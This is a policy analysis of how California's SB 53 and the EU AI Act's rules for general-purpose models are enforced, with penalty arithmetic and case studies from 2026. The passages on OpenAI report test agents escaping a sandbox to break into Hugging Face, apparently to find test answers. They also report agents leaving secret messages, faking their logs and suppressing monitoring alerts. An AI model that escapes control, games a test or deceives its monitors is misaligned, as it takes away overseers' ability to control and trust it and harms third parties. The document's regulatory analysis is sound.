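California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, turned one of the industry's voluntary promises into a legal duty. Since January 1, 2026, it has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek a penalty from a company that does not.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had first tried to pass a stronger bill, SB 1047. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that bill would have required yearly outside audits of AI companies' safety practices and a way to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which left out both requirements.

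### What the law requires

The act (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Operations used in later fine-tuning count towards the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than US$500 million in revenue in the previous year.

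| Duty | Who has it | Deadline | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large developers | Review yearly; publish and justify major changes within 30 days | The public |
| Publish a report on each new model | All frontier developers, but only large ones must summarise their risk assessments | By the day of release | The public |
| Summarise catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
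| Report "critical safety incidents" | All frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The Office or another authority, in confidence |

In the framework, a company has to explain how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and what it does if the model could. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over US$1 billion in damage. But the legislature set no safety standard for companies to meet, so a company could commit to very little in its framework and still meet its commitments. According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis of the bill, developers only have to describe whether and how they manage these risks.

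The policy writer Dean Ball has suggested that AI is changing too fast for legislators to write good technical standards, so prescribing few of them may be a strength of SB 53.

The state can penalise a large developer for failing to publish or submit a required document, failing to report an incident, misleading people about its risks or its compliance, or breaking its own framework. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to US$1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the act does not require him to. Employees who work on safety incidents can sue a company that retaliates against them for reporting a danger. Neither they nor the public can sue a company for ignoring its framework.

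Smaller frontier developers escape the penalty altogether. They must report incidents, but SB 53 provides no fine if they don't.

### What a million dollars buys

A US$1 million penalty is very small for a large AI company. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher compares it with OpenAI's valuation of US$730 billion and Anthropic's revenue, which was then approaching US$20 billion a year. A company with that revenue takes in US$1 million every 26 minutes. Even a company at the law's revenue threshold takes in that much in less than a day.

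Suppose a company's framework requires a new safeguard, and installing it would delay a release and cost the company US$50 million (g). If the company skipped the safeguard, the expected sanction would be at most US$1 million, even if the state were certain to discover the violation and sue (p = e = 1). The company would follow its framework only if its other reasons to do so (n) were worth more than US$49 million to it.

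When obeying California's law is expensive, the fine is too small to deter violations, even with better detection and a more determined attorney general. New York's hiring law has the opposite weakness. Its fines could be large enough, but employers are unlikely to have to pay them.

The fine works better for duties that cost little. If writing up a risk assessment takes US$100,000 of staff time, the maximum penalty of US$1 million is enough to make a company do it as long as p × e is above one in ten. The total could be higher if a court finds several violations, but SB 53 has no rule for counting them.

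A court's finding might hurt a company more than the fine would, because customers, investors and staff would learn of a breach they might never have noticed. That would raise n, but only if the attorney general brought a case.

### Three releases without risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. Forlini (2026) describes the allegation in the Fortune article *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. In May, OpenAI had published the framework the law requires. The framework named four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI had committed to giving each new model a "risk tier" from one to three in every category.

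OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their safety reports gave a tier in any category. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," and added that the law requires companies only to follow the rules they set.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had tested GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under a separate policy, its Preparedness Framework, and published the results. It called that policy the "foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

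The wording of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, gives the company some leeway. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It set no tiers for harmful manipulation, calling its approach exploratory, so the allegation is weak there. It also described most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

The allegation is stronger for the other categories. OpenAI stated without qualification that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and it wrote that it reviews the tiers in each category when deciding whether to accept a risk. SB 53 requires large developers to publish, with each new model, a summary of the assessments they made under their frameworks and of the results. OpenAI may have broken this rule if it assigned tiers and left them out of the summary.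 If it never assigned them, it has to argue that assigning them was not appropriate or practicable.

The omission may be largely a formality for cyberattacks. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" under the Preparedness Framework, meaning that the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own, and the third tier of the newer framework describes much the same ability. The omission is more serious for loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess that risk, so readers could not find an equivalent rating elsewhere. A version of GPT-5.6 was also one of the models that got out of OpenAI's control in July.

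OpenAI wrote in the newer document that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" under California's law, which requires a company to publish its framework and comply with it. OpenAI therefore can't easily dismiss the document as just an explanation of its practices.

A similar dispute had arisen in February over a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project argued that the model's high cyber risk should have triggered extra safeguards under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI conceded to Fortune (2026) that the wording was "ambiguous", but said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, notes that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model's release.

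The state had announced no action over the missing tiers by early December 2026. The attorney general's office has said only that it is monitoring the industry's compliance with California law in general. It may be investigating privately, or it may have judged the violation too minor or too uncertain to pursue. Other companies therefore have little basis for estimating how likely enforcement is.

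The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company risks a penalty if it breaks a detailed promise in its legal framework, but wording such as "where appropriate" gives it a defence. Gallagher reports that Anthropic, too, wrote a separate document for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect, and describes it as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. A company may have a legitimate reason to keep two documents, such as wanting to experiment with a voluntary policy without asking its lawyers to approve every sentence. But the state can then enforce only the weaker promises.

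### A break-in that nobody had to report

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, and OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of them only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

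At an Assembly hearing on August 10, an official of the Office of Emergency Services, Jonathan Snow, said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
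- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below US$1 billion, so only the deception clause could apply. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) thought it arguable that the agents had deceived OpenAI, though little was then known about whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. They found that the hardest requirement to prove was that the incident demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, because the harm was so limited.

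KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a simpler explanation, that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the law's text, because the exclusion covers tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack.

In late August, after Snow's testimony, the independent evaluator METR found more evidence of deception. Agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. These findings make the state's conclusion less secure than it was on August 10, but the question about catastrophic risk remains open.

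The state would have learned little from a mandatory report anyway. Such a report must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The public would not have seen it, since these reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office will publish a yearly summary without company names.

The more basic problem is that, in most cases, the law requires a report only after serious harm. Arnold and Llerena argue that regulators need reports because they can't yet tell how dangerous an incident was. New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents in the same words, so their laws have the same gap. The Office defended itself by saying that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is fair, but it is not a routine incident when a company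 loses control of hundreds of agents and they attack a stranger.

Under the state's interpretation of SB 53, OpenAI would have faced no penalty for keeping quiet, and it published its account voluntarily. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

Wiener now believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, but he had reasons to defend the bill, since he wrote it and was running for Congress when he said this. Outside audits might well have found weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment, but nobody can know whether an auditor would have looked there before July.

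### From subpoena to lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta could investigate without a mandatory report. In September he announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and on September 30 he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

A subpoena can obtain information that a company withholds from outsiders it has invited in. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, study the incident, but only for the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May. Mission Local reports that the researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded.

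In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta says OpenAI responded to the subpoena with mostly public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. He also says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of them, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

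Bonta filed the complaint in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. It rests on two laws that apply to every kind of business. One is California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control while ignoring signs that agents had already escaped. The other is public nuisance law, which deals with interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

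Bonta does not cite SB 53 on the complaint's title page, and the remedies that Xinhua lists do not include its penalty. The law could still matter to the case, because California can treat a breach of another law as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its internal policies, which would breach SB 53 if those policies are part of the framework that the law requires of the company.

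The older laws offer Bonta stronger remedies. The Unfair Competition Law's penalty is only US$2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities he is suing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, each entity would owe US$200,000. But if it counted each person OpenAI had misled, and found a million of them, each entity would owe US$2.5 billion. Bonta is also asking the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, restitution, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. An order to change its testing could cost the company far more than SB 53's maximum fine.

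These are allegations, and OpenAI may defeat them. A public nuisance claim over software testing is unusual, and statements about safety are often too vague for a court to call them false. Still, Bonta's willingness to sue a prominent Californian company is evidence that e is well above zero after a publicised incident that harmed someone else. It is much weaker evidence about e when a risk tier is missing and nobody has been harmed.

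### Did the state single out OpenAI?

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and developed a way to identify agents that depart from its instructions.

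Mission Local reports that systems from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. Pursuing only OpenAI would be selective enforcement if the companies' violations were alike, but outsiders know too little to compare them. OpenAI's case involved hundreds of agents, about 80 losses of control that the company admitted and, if Bonta is right, false assurances and resistance to an investigation. A regulator with limited staff could sensibly begin with OpenAI, much as Gujarat's inspectors concentrated on the plants that looked dirtiest.

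Similar accidents elsewhere also do not rebut the charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told people about its own safeguards. Pusateri's objection is more relevant to the nuisance claim, because a court order that made only OpenAI test more cautiously would slow it down but not its rivals.

The objection also points to a problem with relying on voluntary disclosure. Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's own reports, including an October admission that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. If OpenAI had published less, he would have had less to use. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. This happened in New York, where the city checked only employers that had published a bias audit. Requiring the same disclosures from every company would reduce the disadvantage to those that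 are candid.

Bonta's next steps should make it clearer whether he has treated OpenAI unfairly. His office could ask Anthropic, Meta and Google for the same incident records and explain any difference in how it responds. If it found similar conduct at another company and did nothing, OpenAI's complaint would be much more persuasive.

### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

In August 2026, three months before the lawsuit, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted the law to make developers monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

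These proposals address a gap in SB 53. Much of what the law requires a company to publish is due only when it releases a model, but OpenAI's agents escaped in July during an internal test. Monitoring would still be of limited use to the state unless companies also had to report what they found, including incidents that caused no injury.

Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that the extra requirements could protect OpenAI from competitors that can't afford them, though he accepted that the safeguards may be necessary. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned Newsom that large firms can absorb compliance costs while young ones often cannot. The danger is fairly small as long as the new duties apply only to companies with over US$500 million in revenue, but it would grow if California extended them to smaller companies.

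OpenAI has a reason to want the rules even if it doesn't want to shut out start-ups. It says its new safeguards have already brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". If a law imposes similar costs and delays on its large rivals, OpenAI loses less by being careful.

The request has not yet led to an amendment in force. When California's legislature opened its new session in December 2026, members introduced several AI bills. One would place independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Others concern self-improving AI systems and the protection of workers' and consumers' data.

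SB 53's update procedure would not fix the reporting gap. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers, which may be useful as companies learn to train capable models with less computing power. But the department does not have to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

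### Attempts to override state laws

Federal law can override SB 53, and the law's opponents have repeatedly sought federal action. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters of an override tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) reports that a bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general, including Bonta, objected in a letter to Congress. Congress left the provision out.

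In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override those laws. Gallagher points out that the White House's recommendations included no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks, so nothing would have replaced SB 53.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have since circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create a federal framework and, for three years, block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that nobody has formally introduced the bill, and that it could conflict with some of California's new proposals. The next Congress begins on January 3, 2027.

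In its June 2026 blueprint, which the Institute for Security + Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examines, OpenAI calls for "reverse federalism", meaning a national law based on SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. A single law could spare companies from following several sets of rules, but it could lead to less compliance if the federal government were less willing than the states to enforce it.

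The prospect of a federal override can weaken SB 53 before Congress passes one. Suppose a company believes the attorney general would otherwise sue for half of the violations he knows about, but thinks there is a 40 percent chance that federal law will stop him first. Its estimate of e falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and the expected value of every penalty in the act falls by 40 percent.

Bonta's lawsuit may be better protected than SB 53 because the draft federal act targets laws written specifically for AI development, while California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance apply to any business. OpenAI could still argue that a court order telling it how to test its models would amount to state regulation of AI development.

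## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

A large AI developer can face fines hundreds of times larger under the European Union's AI Act than under California's SB 53. The Act's rules for companies that make general-purpose AI models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission, which enforces them through its AI Office, could not impose fines or otherwise enforce the rules until August 2, 2026.

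A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task and be built into many products. The makers of these models have a legal duty for a year before they can be penalised for breaching it, and that year gives a rough test of how they behave without penalties.

### Duties and a code of practice

Any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market is a provider and must document the model, give useful information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the European Commission, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, and assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives loss of control, cyberattacks and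 chemical or biological weapons as examples of such risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the advanced group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that turns these broad duties into specific steps. Providers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet the duties either way. Those that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show this another way.

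According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code requires a provider to make particular people within the company responsible for overseeing, owning and monitoring the risks of its most advanced models, and for checking that these arrangements work. The provider must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

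Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral were among the first to sign the code, in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list.

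Companies had selfish reasons to sign the code. EUbusiness reported that the Commission planned to spend the first year helping providers comply, particularly those that adhered to the code. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when setting fines. A company might therefore have signed in 2025 to reduce its chance of a large fine later, without caring much about the code itself.

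### A year of duties without penalties

A company that cared only about fines would have done little at first. It could have left a required document unpublished for most of the year and published it just before August 2026, because e in the compliance condition was zero until then. If a company acted earlier than it needed to in order to be ready by that date, that is evidence of n, its other reasons to obey.

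Publishing a training summary is the easiest duty for outsiders to check because the summary must be public, and many companies did it poorly. In March 2026 an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones were hesitant to share information, even in the mandatory summary (Bertuzzi 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). By late August many developers had still published few details or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

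The larger companies may have delayed because they feared lawsuits. Copyright owners could use a detailed summary as evidence, much as a rejected job applicant in New York could use a published bias audit. The work of writing a summary is an unlikely explanation, since these companies had the most resources to do it.

Providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance, according to Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a copy of the Commission's guidance. A missing summary for one of these older models is therefore not yet a violation and should not be counted as one.

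Outsiders can see much less of what providers did about safety. Under the code, companies send their safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, and have to publish summaries only if this would help assess or reduce the risks. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers have signed the code and are implementing it, and the AI Office has held regular "technical compliance dialogues" to improve their practices. This is some evidence that providers comply without sanctions, but the Commission does not identify any practice that a company changed.

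In the spring of 2026 the Commission also wanted access to new models that could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It could not yet demand this, so it had to rely on the companies' goodwill. OpenAI offered access to its model in May, as LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said talks with Anthropic had not got that far, according to the American radio station KFGO. Anthropic later offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, Pisonero Hernández writes in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. OpenAI's motive may have been partly commercial, since LaCasse describes competitors presenting themselves as alternatives while access to such models remained uncertain.

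In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. According to a report carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext, EU officials said both companies had told them privately before the news became public. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post. The officials were in a better position to know. But the companies' openness is poor evidence that they would comply without the threat of fines, because both knew that the Commission was about to gain the power to impose them.

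### Preparing for rules that do not yet bite

Companies may also change their behaviour because they expect enforcement later. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. They found that awareness of responsible AI had grown and work on it had become more routine and professional, although staff often lacked training and support. They advise policymakers to use the "signaling power of anticipated regulation" to get companies to build their capacity for this work.

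This fits the compliance condition if a company looks ahead. Suppose building a safety team takes eighteen months. A company that believes the Commission will start imposing fines in August 2026 has to start hiring in February 2025, before the duties apply. Its decision depends on the values of p, e and F that it expects in 2026.

The review provides limited evidence for such an effect. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so few could separate the effect of expected regulation from that of other changes, such as growing public concern about AI. Employees might also emphasise regulation because it helps them persuade managers to fund their work. The review ends in the month the EU's duties for model providers began, so it cannot show what companies did during the year without penalties.

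The training summaries suggest that an approaching deadline has less effect on a duty that a company can perform at the last minute. A company can write a summary in a few weeks, but it can't build a safety team that quickly. Comparing the number of summaries published in the months before August 2026 with the number published soon afterwards would help test this explanation.

### From a question to a fine

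Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to put increasing pressure on a provider.

| Step | What the Commission may do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Ask for the provider's documents or other information, with a deadline | The information is necessary for judging compliance |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so | The information is insufficient, or there may be a systemic risk |
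| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Ask the provider to comply or to reduce a risk | For a systemic risk, an evaluation has raised serious concern |
| Restriction (Article 93) | Ask the provider to limit the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it | The step is necessary and appropriate |
| Fine (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

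A request for information must mention the possible fines for false or incomplete answers, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. The Commission doesn't have to complete every step before it fines a company. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists separate grounds for a fine, including breaking the Act's rules, ignoring a request for information and refusing access to a model.

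The AI Office is still developing some of its methods. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts for advice on "embedded evaluations" of the most advanced models.

All of these steps are optional, since the Act says only that the Commission "may" take them. Member states pushed for similar discretion over certain AI systems while negotiating a revision of the Act in 2026. An early draft required the AI Office to open proceedings when it had reasonable suspicions. According to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act*, the next draft merely allowed it to investigate.

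The Commission can also settle a case by accepting a provider's offer to reduce a systemic risk and making that offer binding. A binding commitment gives the Commission something specific to enforce, unlike the promises that finance ministers accepted from France and Germany in 2003.

### How likely a fine has to be

A provider with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. If it has no other reason to obey (n = 0), breaking a rule stops being profitable when the chance of that fine, p × e, reaches g divided by €600 million.

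If a safeguard would cost the provider €50 million and the penalty for omitting it is €600 million, the provider breaks even on omitting it when the chance of being penalized is 50 ÷ 600, or about 8.3 percent. California's much smaller penalty could not deter a similar violation.

| Cost of obeying (g) | Break-even chance of a €600 million fine | Break-even chance of a €60 million fine |
|---|---|---|
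| €1 million | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| €50 million | 8.3% | 83% |
| €700 million | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |

The Commission sets the size of the fine, so a provider may reasonably expect less than the maximum. In 2016 the Commission proposed fines of zero for Spain and Portugal. If a provider expects only a tenth of the maximum, it may decide against installing a €50 million safeguard even when a fine is likely.

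Obeying a rule could cost a provider €700 million if it meant delaying a flagship model for months. The provider would worry more about losing the European market. If it made a fifth of its sales in the EU, a restriction on all its models could cost it up to €4 billion a year in revenue. But the restriction would also hurt European businesses that relied on those models, which makes the threat less credible.

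The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3 percent of a provider's turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage cap favours companies that are growing fast. If a provider's turnover has tripled since that year, the cap is only 1 percent of its current turnover. The €15 million cap applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could be fined 30 percent of it.

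### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv on August 26 that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, which fits this date. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) gives September 1, but that was the day the Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing.

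More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, as Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Virkkunen did not name them. She told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about safety:

- how they protect their models from theft by people or by AI;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
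- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. It contacted developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered its informal questions. Unlike New York City's checks on published bias audits, this makes it riskier for developers to stay silent.

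The Commission's choice of companies for the safety questions is harder to judge. Virkkunen said the Commission did not send them to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some. This may have been a sensible way to save time, but outsiders can't rule out favouritism without knowing which companies were left out and what they had disclosed.

The first requests carried only a mild threat. Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information". Euractiv explains that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request, and the company then risks a fine for failing to respond.

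The Commission followed up in October with questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on October 9. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews, the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

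On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that they could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

If both investigations go ahead, the Commission will be harder to accuse of selective enforcement than California, which has sued only OpenAI. But the Act may not cover these incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it applies to models that escape from a test. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.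 The exemption would be a weaker defence for a model that was already on the market when it was tested.

### Staff and political will

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported at the end of July that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people. Earlier in the year, Virkkunen had told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The figures may describe different units or dates. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission is adding staff.

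Pour Demain, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger AI oversight, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The present staff of 36 is less alarming than it sounds, because few companies build the most advanced models. If there are a dozen, that is three people for each company, while Gujarat's pollution regulator had roughly 20,000 plants to oversee. Still, three people can't easily keep up with a company that releases several models a year.

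The AI Office also depends heavily on what providers tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which Pour Demain, two other organisations and researchers including Stuart Russell ask EU leaders to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, for example about computing power and test results. Without such checks, p may be low for a company that misreports its results, even if the AI Office reads every document carefully.

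Even with a larger staff, the Commission might not be willing to punish a company. It calls its compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and said it would, if anything, intensify them after August 2026. Talking can solve problems faster than a legal case, and companies may be more candid when not facing a fine. But a provider that would lose money by cooperating has little reason to do so unless it believes the Commission will eventually act. The open letter urges the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

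The Commission also has a diplomatic reason to hesitate to enforce the rules. Most leading developers are American, and in August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. If a fine on an American company led to tariffs on European exports, it could cost the EU far more than it raised. The World Bank may have faced similar pressure over its loans to American allies.

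### Complaints and whistleblowers

The AI Office has opened several channels for reporting violations, and the European Commission says it will treat reports confidentially. Any person or organisation can complain about an AI system that the Office supervises, such as a chatbot from the company that made the underlying model. People who work with a provider can use a secure whistleblower tool, which covers models as well as finished systems. Companies that build products on someone else's model can report that model's provider through a separate channel.

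These companies should be better informants than the job applicants New York relied on. They know which model they are using, they receive technical information about it, and they may lose money if that information is wrong. But they may be reluctant to accuse a supplier they depend on.

Employees are more likely to know about violations that leave no trace outside the company, such as a risk assessment that nobody carried out. Their reports could raise p considerably. The Commission would still have to decide whether to act on them.

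### Delays to the high-risk rules

National authorities enforce much of the rest of the AI Act, and many governments were slow to prepare. Each of the 27 member states was supposed to notify the Commission of a single contact point by August 2, 2025. Only eight had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament think tank briefing cited by 高. These delays affect the rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, lending and policing, but not the AI Office's direct power over model providers.

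Most rules for high-risk AI were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

The Commission proposed the change in November 2025, citing delays in preparing technical standards and in naming national authorities and testing bodies. According to Lawfare, the original proposal tied the new dates to the readiness of those standards. Waiting for standards is reasonable, because without them a company may not know how much testing is enough, and different authorities may judge the same system differently. The postponement applies to every company, so it is not selective. The omnibus also tightened some rules. From December 2, 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without consent.

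Civil-society groups, including European Digital Rights, opposed the omnibus as a rollback of people's rights. The strongest argument against the delay is that people whom an AI system unfairly rejects for a job or a loan have to wait another sixteen months for the Act's high-risk protections. The delay also gives companies that spent money to meet the original deadline no advantage over those that did nothing.

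Postponing a deadline may also make the next one less believable. Suppose that obeying the high-risk rules for their first year would cost a company €4 million, while ignoring them would bring an expected fine of €10 million if the deadline held. A company that is sure of the deadline will prepare. If it thinks there is a 70 percent chance of another postponement, it expects to lose only €3 million by ignoring the rules, so it will wait. It will stop preparing once it puts that chance above 60 percent.

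Governments could reduce that doubt by naming their authorities and finishing the standards well before December 2027. If they are late again, the Commission will have the same reasons to ask for more time, and companies that expected a delay will have been right not to prepare.

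## Designing AI rules that will be enforced

To get companies to obey an AI rule, a legislature can change any term in the compliance condition: the chance of detection (p), the chance that the enforcer then acts (e), the sanction (F) or companies' other reasons to obey (n). The bills and drafts that members of the US Congress circulated in 2026 deal mostly with detection and sanctions. They do less to raise the chance that the enforcer acts, even though the lenders who paid Kenya and the finance ministers who spared France and Germany knew about the violations.

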